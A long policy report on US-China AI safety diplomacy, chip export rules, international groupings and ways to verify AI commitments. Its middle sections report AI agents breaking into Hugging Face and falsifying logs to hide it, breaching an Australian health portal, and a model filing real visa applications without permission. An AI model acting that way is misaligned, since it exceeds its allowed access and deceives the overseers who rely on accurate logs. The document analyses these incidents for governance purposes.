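Two days before the announcement, Donald Trump said he expected no move towards guardrails. He wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and said China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The channel is compatible with that position because a government can promise to warn another about accidents without promising to limit what its companies build.

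In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for serious incidents, but it was still not operational by mid-November, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. The two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in an earlier report that for a channel to work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. They would probably also need technical staff for the job. California and China already have reporting rules, but California's law sends the reports to state officials, not to Washington.

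The two countries may find it hard to agree on which incidents count. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

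During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Triolo's test would have required the United States to tell China about this, even though both companies are American. Chan's test might not have, since no hospital closed. The United States might well prefer Chan's narrower test, because such a report would show a rival how an American laboratory lost control of its systems. Triolo thought the channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information.

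The channel also gives other countries no known right to a warning. Australia, an American ally, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, China would have no duty under the channel to tell Australia. The United States might pass on what it learned, but that would depend on its friendship with Australia and on how much China let it share.

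### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that the two sides would use the talks to work out ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. They announced no agreement on either. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said that the Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

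Xi called on the United States and China to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he was right, this goes well beyond Xi and Joe Biden's 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

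There is reason to be careful with Bessent's account, which he gave in a television interview and which no published joint text confirms. The words Xi reportedly used were general and did not mention the armed forces. It is also unclear what the promise would rule out, since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is, in some sense, involved.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI during his visit to China and had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimum level. Asked what a minimum level meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece. His tone was warmer than in September. But it is hard to comply with or break a guardrail that nobody has defined, so for now the remark is better treated as a sign of willingness than as a commitment.

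### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. It began in December 2025, when Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed a declaration with the United States. By June 2026 it had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, and 35 economies had signed a related statement on AI opportunity.

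The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was meant to reduce reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance as leverage, not to isolate any one country. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it more bluntly as a coalition to compete with China. The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention China, but the members' complaints about overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices" are ones Washington has made about China for years.

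The declaration describes trustworthy AI systems as essential to the members' security, but it includes no request to test models, report accidents or limit training runs. Members say instead that they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. This access is the members-only benefit, and so far it is mostly a prospect. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results by the summer of 2026 and warned that it would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits from it.

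On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that ten of the participants had made further commitments in the San Francisco Declaration. They are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose a significant risk to national security. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI supply chains rely on, and to coordinate against economic coercion.

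Security in this declaration mostly means protecting the technology from rivals and thieves, whereas AI safety commitments are usually about protecting people from the technology. The two overlap where a dangerous model could be stolen, because a thief who copied its weights could remove the developer's safeguards and pass the model to anyone. The declaration covers software and knowledge as well as hardware, so cooperation under it might make such a theft less likely, but it would not address careless releases by developers themselves.

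### A chip rule for other countries' data centres

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new export rule on the same day. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Chinese companies cannot buy the best American chips, but until now many could rent them in places like Malaysia.

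The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch.

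A limit of 750 chips is low for training frontier models. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about five months to reach 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. So the rule would let a Chinese company train a model abroad with as much compute as R1, but not one large enough to meet most proposed compute thresholds. The 300 or so servers that the Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia would have held about 2,400 chips at the usual eight each, more than three times the limit.

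The rule also makes data centres find out who their customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must get information about the centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the centre refuses, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains a model for a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre with chips already installed may need permission if it starts serving such customers. Centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

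In the invented example, state D owed A nothing, and A could not find out who was using D's servers. Under a rule like this one, A would still have no claim against D's government, but D's data centres would have to collect some of the missing information to get more chips.

The rule applies to America's partners as well. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some companies, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Chip designers based in Israel that do not already have special approval cannot qualify for the status that would let factories make their most advanced designs without a licence. So three of the nine partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration faced new restrictions within a week.

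One could defend this by arguing that a club's benefits should depend on conduct, and BIS does say that the countries it added carry a higher risk that chips will reach unauthorised users. But a licence requirement for a whole country treats a careful data centre in Singapore much like a careless one, so partners may reasonably ask what they gained by signing.

Commerce also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or put companies on its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers. Governments seem to be paying attention. In the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Fear of American restrictions is a plausible motive, although Malaysia also has its own reasons to want to know how much electricity its data centres need.

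### Could the chip rule carry a safety condition?

A safety requirement would be technically easy to add to chip export controls. BIS already has a threshold, a licence and a duty to ask who the customers are. It could also ask whether a customer plans a training run above a certain size, and refuse chips to data centres that host such runs without a safety test. Pax Silica members could do the same for the chips and equipment they export, so that a data centre could not avoid the requirement by changing suppliers.

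The first difficulty is that the rule applies only to customers from some countries. An American company can rent the same servers and train an equally dangerous model without triggering the control on data centres. If safety tests applied only to Chinese customers, the Chinese government would conclude, with some justification, that safety was an excuse for holding its companies back. A condition meant to become a general norm would have to cover American developers too, at home and abroad.

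Washington has also been moving the other way. The same rule formally rescinded most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That control was meant to keep models from rivals, and the government never enforced it, so rescinding it did little harm to AI safety. But it was one of the few US legal provisions that attached a consequence to a compute threshold.

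Chips would also have to remain scarce. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making them, and that it has ordered few of the H200s it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own chips. If Chinese factories can eventually supply data centres in other countries, those centres could do without American chips and the conditions attached to them.

These arrangements therefore look unlikely to require a full safety test soon. Smaller conditions would fit them better, such as requiring data centres to protect model weights against theft or to tell their own governments when an AI agent escapes onto the internet. Both would serve the security aims the San Francisco signatories have already accepted, and members could adopt them without first agreeing on how dangerous frontier models are.

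### The organisation in Shanghai

China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides China, Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founding members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

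The organisation is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". This stated aim gives safety a larger place than Pax Silica does, but Xinhua mentions no test, threshold or duty to report incidents. The next day, at an AI conference in the same city, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, so the organisation may try to write some. Signatories will probably have to ratify the agreement before it binds them.

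Of the countries that Xinhua names, only China has developers near the frontier. If the organisation adopted a safety test for frontier models, the other five would give up very little by accepting it. The test would matter mainly if China applied it to its own companies, which it could do without an international organisation. The organisation could still affect how governments buy and use AI, since Chinese companies will probably supply many of its members, and a shared standard for those products could spread quickly.

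### The safety institutes' network

The network of government institutes that test AI systems is the only group that works mainly on technical safety. It grew out of the Seoul summit in May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists its ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done in their own names.

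The members have run several joint tests. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out a common exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2025 a larger group tested two openly available models in ten languages, and another exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes mainly wanted to find out whether different teams testing the same model could get comparable results. This work is slow, but A and B could not carry out promise (b) without it, because both would need to trust the test results.

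China has been absent from the network from the start, although its models are among those most in need of testing. Adan and colleagues thought that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested bringing in individual Chinese scientists or university centres as non-voting associates or observers. CnAISDA, China's own network of institutions, could now join on those terms. If Washington and Beijing start sharing ways of testing models, as Bessent proposed before Shenzhen, this might partly make up for China's absence without changing the network's membership.

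Adding members has drawbacks. Some of the tests show how a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and Adan and colleagues expected institutes to share these only with governments they already trust with intelligence. They also warned that companies might stop volunteering their models for tests if institutes shared the results more widely. A network open to every country could end up sharing only what was safe to publish anyway, though that would still be useful to countries that are just starting.

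### States that belong to more than one group

The groups overlap despite the rivalry between their leaders. Six of the ten San Francisco signatories were also among the ten initial members of the institutes' network. Canada is in that network but not in Pax Silica, and Bean reports that critics of the initiative have noted Canada's absence.

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a state that has avoided choosing. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) listed it as a member in June, and three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the agreement in Shanghai. Indonesia also signed in Shanghai. It has not joined Pax Silica, but Bean names it as a country that might later be included in an American project to track shipments through ports, and it now needs licences for advanced chips. India signed the San Francisco Declaration and voted for Russia's draft on AI at the UN in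 the same month. There may be more such cases, since Xinhua names only a few of the 29 founding members.

A state can easily belong to both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation while neither requires much of its members. Kazakhstan can support both reliable supply chains and safe and fair AI without contradicting itself. That would change if Pax Silica required its members to keep Chinese companies out of their data centres, or if the Shanghai organisation adopted standards that only Chinese products met. Until then, states in both groups could help spread safety rules. For example, they would have a reason to ask the two groups to use the same form for reporting incidents, so that they only had to fill in one.

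### Who objects, and the case for starting small

When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed groupings and divisions along ideological lines. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of politicising the supply chain. The chip rule, which took effect four days after the declaration, lends this complaint some support. But China was willing to set up a two-member incident channel, so it seems to object less to small groups than to groups that exclude it.

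The United States objects to global rules. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed worldwide regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. The bilateral channel avoids both objections because it is not global and it includes China. This may be why it exists even though the two governments agree on little else about AI.

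Several experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting thought modest steps were the right ones. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough, but said even a modest agreement could be something to build on.

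History gives this view some support. The Partial Test Ban Treaty started small and grew, but it was open to other states from the start, while the INF Treaty had no way to add them. The incident channel currently looks more like the INF Treaty, though governments could change that fairly easily by publishing the list of reportable incidents and letting other governments use it.

The two governments must first agree on the list of incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. If they agreed there on a short list and a duty officer at each end of the line, the September announcement would become a promise that either government could be shown to have broken.

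## How could the leading countries check each other's AI commitments?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence that could convince others a government has broken a promise. The United States and China have not agreed on any way to verify AI commitments, and they have not yet defined the guardrails that Trump and Xi discussed in November. The history of arms control gives some idea of who might do the checking, and technical researchers have worked out what inspectors would need to examine.

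### Who inspects whom

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements dated from 1817 to 2021. In April 2026, about 60 researchers, professionals and students spent two days studying it for lessons about AI. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by one of the teams (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), sorts the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the top level, inspectors have a right of access and can confirm what states say. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth level, with none of these provisions, is the largest group, at nearly 40% of the agreements.

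That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it gives an 1817 agreement the same weight as one that nearly every state has joined, and because a treaty without inspectors can still be easy to check, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty was. Wan and colleagues also describe the top level as inspection by an independent body, although their examples include the INF Treaty, whose parties inspected each other.

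Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with inspections in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that inspection requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. But the United States and the Soviet Union had little trust in each other when they agreed to inspections under the INF missile treaty, so fear of secret cheating may matter more than trust. If so, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing does not rule out inspections of AI.

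In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues looked at who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements. A mechanism is one arrangement for checking, such as a right to visit missile bases. The table combines their counts and percentages. An institution here is either a body the treaty created or an existing one that its parties use.

| Mechanisms | Parties inspect each other | An institution inspects | Total |
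|---|---|---|---|
| In agreements between two states | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| In agreements among more states | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |
| Challenge inspections among these | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A challenge inspection is one that a state demands because it suspects a breach. On these figures, 43% of the institutions' mechanisms cover such inspections, compared with 5% of the mechanisms in which parties inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credibility matters most when states are accusing each other. That is plausible, since a state that sends its own officials into a rival's laboratory will look like it is spying. But the same pattern would appear if large treaties tended to include both an institution and a right to demand challenge inspections.

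The method has other limits. The team classified each mechanism by the type of inspector, the number of parties, the purpose of the check and the inspectors' access, but did not explain its classification rules in its short write-up. A treaty with ten kinds of visit counts ten times, so a few detailed treaties may account for much of the result. The data also describe the checks that treaties permit, some of which states may never use. No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even in Syria.

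There is also no one obvious way to decide which treaty has the strongest checks. *Trust but Quantify*, by another Uppsala team (Miars, Riley and colleagues), scores the 31 agreements on six features, including how deep the access goes and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. The team's tool lets users choose how much each feature counts, and the ranking changes with their choices.

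### What changes when more states join

Inspections between two states depend largely on reciprocity. If B turns away A's inspectors, A can turn away B's. This works as long as both have something to inspect. In a group of ten where only two have large data centres, the other eight give up almost nothing by admitting inspectors, and they have little leverage because refusing inspections in return would withhold almost nothing.

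If an agreement has only two members, each opens its data centres to just one foreign government, but that is the government it least wants there. An agency with staff from many countries creates more possible leaks, but it can keep what it sees confidential and tell the members only whether a state has complied. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while parties that inspect each other look more closely at particular items.

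Costs also change as more states join. Two states that inspect each other need two arrangements, one in each direction, but ten would need 90. A shared agency would need only ten, one with each state, although its members would also have to pay for its offices, laboratories and training.

The hardest thing to change is who judges a breach. In a two-state agreement each side judges for itself, and the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how long the two can disagree. A neutral agency can establish facts that other governments accept, but it usually cannot punish anyone. The IAEA's main recourse is to refer apparent violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can both veto action there, so a neutral agency would help less against either of them than against a state without a veto.

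A and B could also set up a joint agency, as Argentina and Brazil did in 1991 after both had run secret nuclear programmes. The agency sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, all under the same rules.

### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what inspectors would have to find out, but leaves open who would inspect. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been peer reviewed. It covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, such as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

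In their scheme, a state first declares what large groups of chips it has and what it uses them for. The other side then has to establish four things:

- The declared training or use really happened as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared data centres big enough to matter.

A government that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is only about as effective as its weakest part. For example, perfect records from declared sites are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared sites.

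Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could back each other up. One uses features built into the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips from outside. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss many of the same methods and estimate how soon each could be ready. The table draws mostly on these two studies.

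| Check | What it can show | Does it exist today? | Time needed | Does it require consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state says it owns and runs | Yes, in other fields | Little | Yes |
| Remote observation and intelligence | Where large sites are, and sometimes what happens inside | Yes | Little or none | No |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | Yes, in other fields | Little | Yes |
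| Records of what chips computed | Whether there was capacity left for a secret training run | Only in part | Probably years | Yes |
| Features in or beside chips | Where a chip is and what it runs | In part, but not securely enough | Years for most | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know | Yes | Little | Yes for interviews, not always for whistleblowers |

"Feasible" has a narrow meaning in this research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of such checks, covers only whether the technology could work, and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A method can therefore be technically ready to use but unacceptable to every government.

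### Declarations, satellites and visits

A declaration proves nothing by itself, but inspectors can compare it with what they find. Sales records offer another check, since so few companies make advanced chips. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, which would include model weights and training code. An enemy could use the list to choose targets in a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

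Countries can use national technical means, such as satellites, to monitor each other without permission. Arms control treaties have often protected this kind of monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, borrows its wording on this from the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. Each side in the ABM Treaty promised not to interfere with the other's remote monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A and B could similarly promise not to disguise their data centres.

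Satellite images can show a huge building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model, answering users' questions or idle. Baker and colleagues therefore treat them only as a supplement. Intelligence services can learn more by recruiting insiders or intercepting messages, but other governments find such evidence hard to check, and a service may not want to reveal how it got it. The United States, for example, accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty three years before it publicly named the missile.

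Physical inspection is the most straightforward of the stronger checks, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as possible now. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre, compare the total with the declaration and install cameras to check that none leave. The usual model is the IAEA, which combines accounts of nuclear material with visits, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. AI inspectors couldn't take such samples, because a training run leaves nothing to collect.

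Visits take a lot of staff and reveal little about what happens between visits. There may also be many sites to inspect. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to cover even fairly small ones. Inspections would be easier if most chips were in a few countries. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, more of their chips would be under one government.

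### What 20 inspections can show

Inspectors who cannot visit every site can choose some at random. Suppose B declares a large number of data centres and has misreported 5% of them. Each randomly chosen site then has a 95% chance of being honest. The chance that 20 inspections all land on honest sites is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of finding at least one false report is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

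A would need 59 inspections to reach 95% confidence. These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a false report. If they miss one false report in five, 20 inspections give only a 56% chance of detection, and A would need 74 to reach 95%.

The 5% figure fits a state that cheats at many sites, but B may need only one data centre for a secret training run. If B misreports one of its 100 sites, 20 random inspections have a 20% chance of finding it, and A would need 95 inspections for a 95% chance. A would do better to inspect the largest sites every time and choose at random among the rest.

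Sampling also cannot reveal undeclared sites, because inspectors choose sites from B's list. Even if A inspected every declared site and found no errors, B could still have data centres that it left off the list.

A would need other evidence to judge whether the list was complete. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and the data centres may be hard to spot. If factories had shipped 500,000 chips to B and its declared sites held 450,000, A would have a good reason to ask about the other 50,000. Tracking works much less well for chips that a country makes itself and for those sold before anyone kept records.

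### Finding out what the chips did

A chip count shows only what a data centre could do, so inspectors could use compute accounting to find out what it did. The data centre records each job and the chip-hours it used. Inspectors test some of the records by rerunning parts of the jobs and checking that the results match. They then add up the recorded hours and check whether the chips had enough unrecorded hours left for a forbidden training run.

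With the chips assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 30,000 chips provides about 263 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 74% of those hours to exclude such a run. If B had ten such data centres and could link them, the run would need less than 3% of their combined chip-hours, and the inspectors' margin of error would have to be smaller than that.

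Re-running jobs also requires a computing centre that both sides trust, and none exists. Power meters and devices that monitor the traffic between chips could supply independent evidence, but both still have unsolved technical problems. A simpler idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. Such a group can run a model that answers users' questions, but it can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the links but would not have to see any code.

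Another approach is to have the chips produce the evidence. Some already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could then log what the chip does. A chip could also show roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to servers in known places. But a government that owns the chips has plenty of time and money to tamper with them, and Baker and colleagues expect that current versions would not withstand this.

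One proposed way to check commitments is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip, checks what the chip does and can restrict it. A protective case would disable the chip if anyone tried to open the case. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Making and installing enough of them would take longer.

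Rivals would also have to trust whoever makes the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexHEGs, that the two sides could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or use two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip does anything. They also suggest taking apart about one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, by the same arithmetic as for inspections. A large secret training run needs thousands of chips, so sampling has a fair chance of catching the preparations for one, but it would be nearly useless against someone who needed only one compromised device to steal a model.

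People are a simpler source of evidence. Training a frontier model involves many engineers, and any of them might tell an inspector about an undeclared run or contradict a colleague in an interview. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a site, though with officials of the inspected state in the room. Nobody knows how well this would work for AI. It would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal or frightened they were. An engineer who exposed a secret state project in China would probably risk more than one who exposed an American company, so whistleblowing might reveal American violations more often than Chinese ones.

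### Could A check promise (b)?

Promise (b) forbids training a model past the compute threshold before an agreed safety test. With methods available today, A could get a list of B's data centres, count chips at some of them, watch for new construction and encourage B's engineers to talk. A would then know roughly how many models B could train past the threshold in a year, but not whether B had trained any.

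A would also need to know that the test was genuine. B could test a harmless model and train a different one, so inspectors would have to match the tested weights to the training run. They would also have to establish when the test took place, because (b) requires it before the threshold, not just before release. Researchers are still learning how to measure what models can do, so the test might miss the danger, and A could have excellent evidence that B had kept its commitment even though the commitment had made nobody safer.

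The other limit is that an agreement that relied only on visits to B would almost certainly miss the secret run in D, because D's data centre is not on B's list and D has not agreed to any checks. A might still hear of the run from an engineer or notice a mismatch in sales records.

So a first version of (b) might have to promise less. A and B could declare their largest data centres and let inspectors count the chips while they developed ways to check individual training runs. A would learn nothing definite about any one model, but it would be less likely to misjudge B's total capacity.

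### Would inspections give away secrets?

AI companies have good reason to worry that inspectors could leak their secrets. A model's weights may fit on a few drives, and whoever copies them gets the product of billions of dollars of work. Training methods are valuable too, and the data can include users' private information. Any of these would be especially useful to the rival government that sends the inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that avoiding such leaks has been politically crucial to verification in the past.

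The objection is weak for chip counts and much stronger for checks on what the chips computed. An inspector can count chips and check their connections without seeing any code, although a rival would learn from the total how much computing power the country has.

The main technical remedy is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that runs an approved program on encrypted data and releases only the result. One country would supply its model and the other its test questions, and both would learn whether the model passed without seeing the other's input. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A small computing centre guarded by both governments could serve the same purpose if it were designed to let a lot of information in and only a few words out.

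These remedies fit the problem well, but they are not ready for use between hostile governments. A has to keep its test questions secret so that B can't train its model to pass them, and B has to limit access to its model so that A can't steal it. The remedies therefore depend on hardware that neither side can break into, which the researchers say does not yet exist. Until it does, a government that wants more certainty has to accept more physical access. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about this trade-off because physical access can often replace missing technology, but it is also the one that companies and security services are most likely to resist.

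Past treaties give some reassurance that intrusive checks need not deter states from ratifying. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, another study from the Uppsala event, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues found no significant link between how intrusive a treaty's checks were and how many signatories failed to ratify it. If anything, slightly fewer failed to ratify the treaties with more checks. The evidence is thin, because the team measured intrusiveness by counting mechanisms, and negotiators rarely sign a treaty with checks that their governments would find intolerable. The team adds that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with looser rules.

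Rival governments already try to steal AI models and would probably continue without an agreement, so inspections should be judged by how much they add to that risk. A few escorted visits to count chips would add little, but giving inspectors direct access to model weights would add a great deal, and it seems reasonable to refuse it for now. Inspections could also cause harm unrelated to theft. A device that can check a chip may also be able to switch it off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown order.

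### Why incident reports depend on domestic law

Promise (a), to report serious incidents within 72 hours, is easier to keep than (b) but in some ways harder to check, because there is no list of incidents to sample from. If A hears nothing from B for six months, B may have had no incidents or may have hidden several. Victims sometimes notice a break-in by an AI agent, and employees sometimes disclose incidents, but if a company catches an agent inside its own laboratory, there may be no evidence anywhere else.

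B's government may not know either, since it relies on its companies to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent American example. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, none of which were processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October.

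If the 72 hours had run from the first application, the deadline would have passed in the spring. If they ran from the company's discovery, the other government would have to rely on the company for the date. A and B would need to specify when the 72 hours start, and both would need a law requiring companies to keep records that someone could use to check the date.

No US federal statute or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 doesn't require such reports either. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a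 reporting process. It warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the force is not a regulator, and the incident-handling practices that three federal agencies published the next day are voluntary.

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in early December that the companies had promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A committee that will judge whether they keep the accord is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make the companies' reports more reliable, but hiring them would not give the government a right to receive those reports.

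Several proposals in Congress would require reports of AI incidents or risks. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that would give independent evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk they found in a model. Such a report would warn of something that might happen, whereas incident reports cover what has already happened. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for safety laws but considers the outcome uncertain with a Republican president.

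The government also needs people who can understand the reports. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year. Britain's institute has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released only one. The British institute also tests American models, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that the US government spends very little on this work.

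China's government has more power over its companies. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in the Tribune, a policy issued in May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping agents that misbehave. Regulators have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, and officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

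Lee and Hedlin argue that China lacks a single agency with both authority and expertise. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the economic planning commission share responsibility. Many of the best technical people work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. China's developers also publish the weights of many models. Once anyone can download a model, its developer may never hear about an incident it causes, so even a strict reporting law would miss some incidents.

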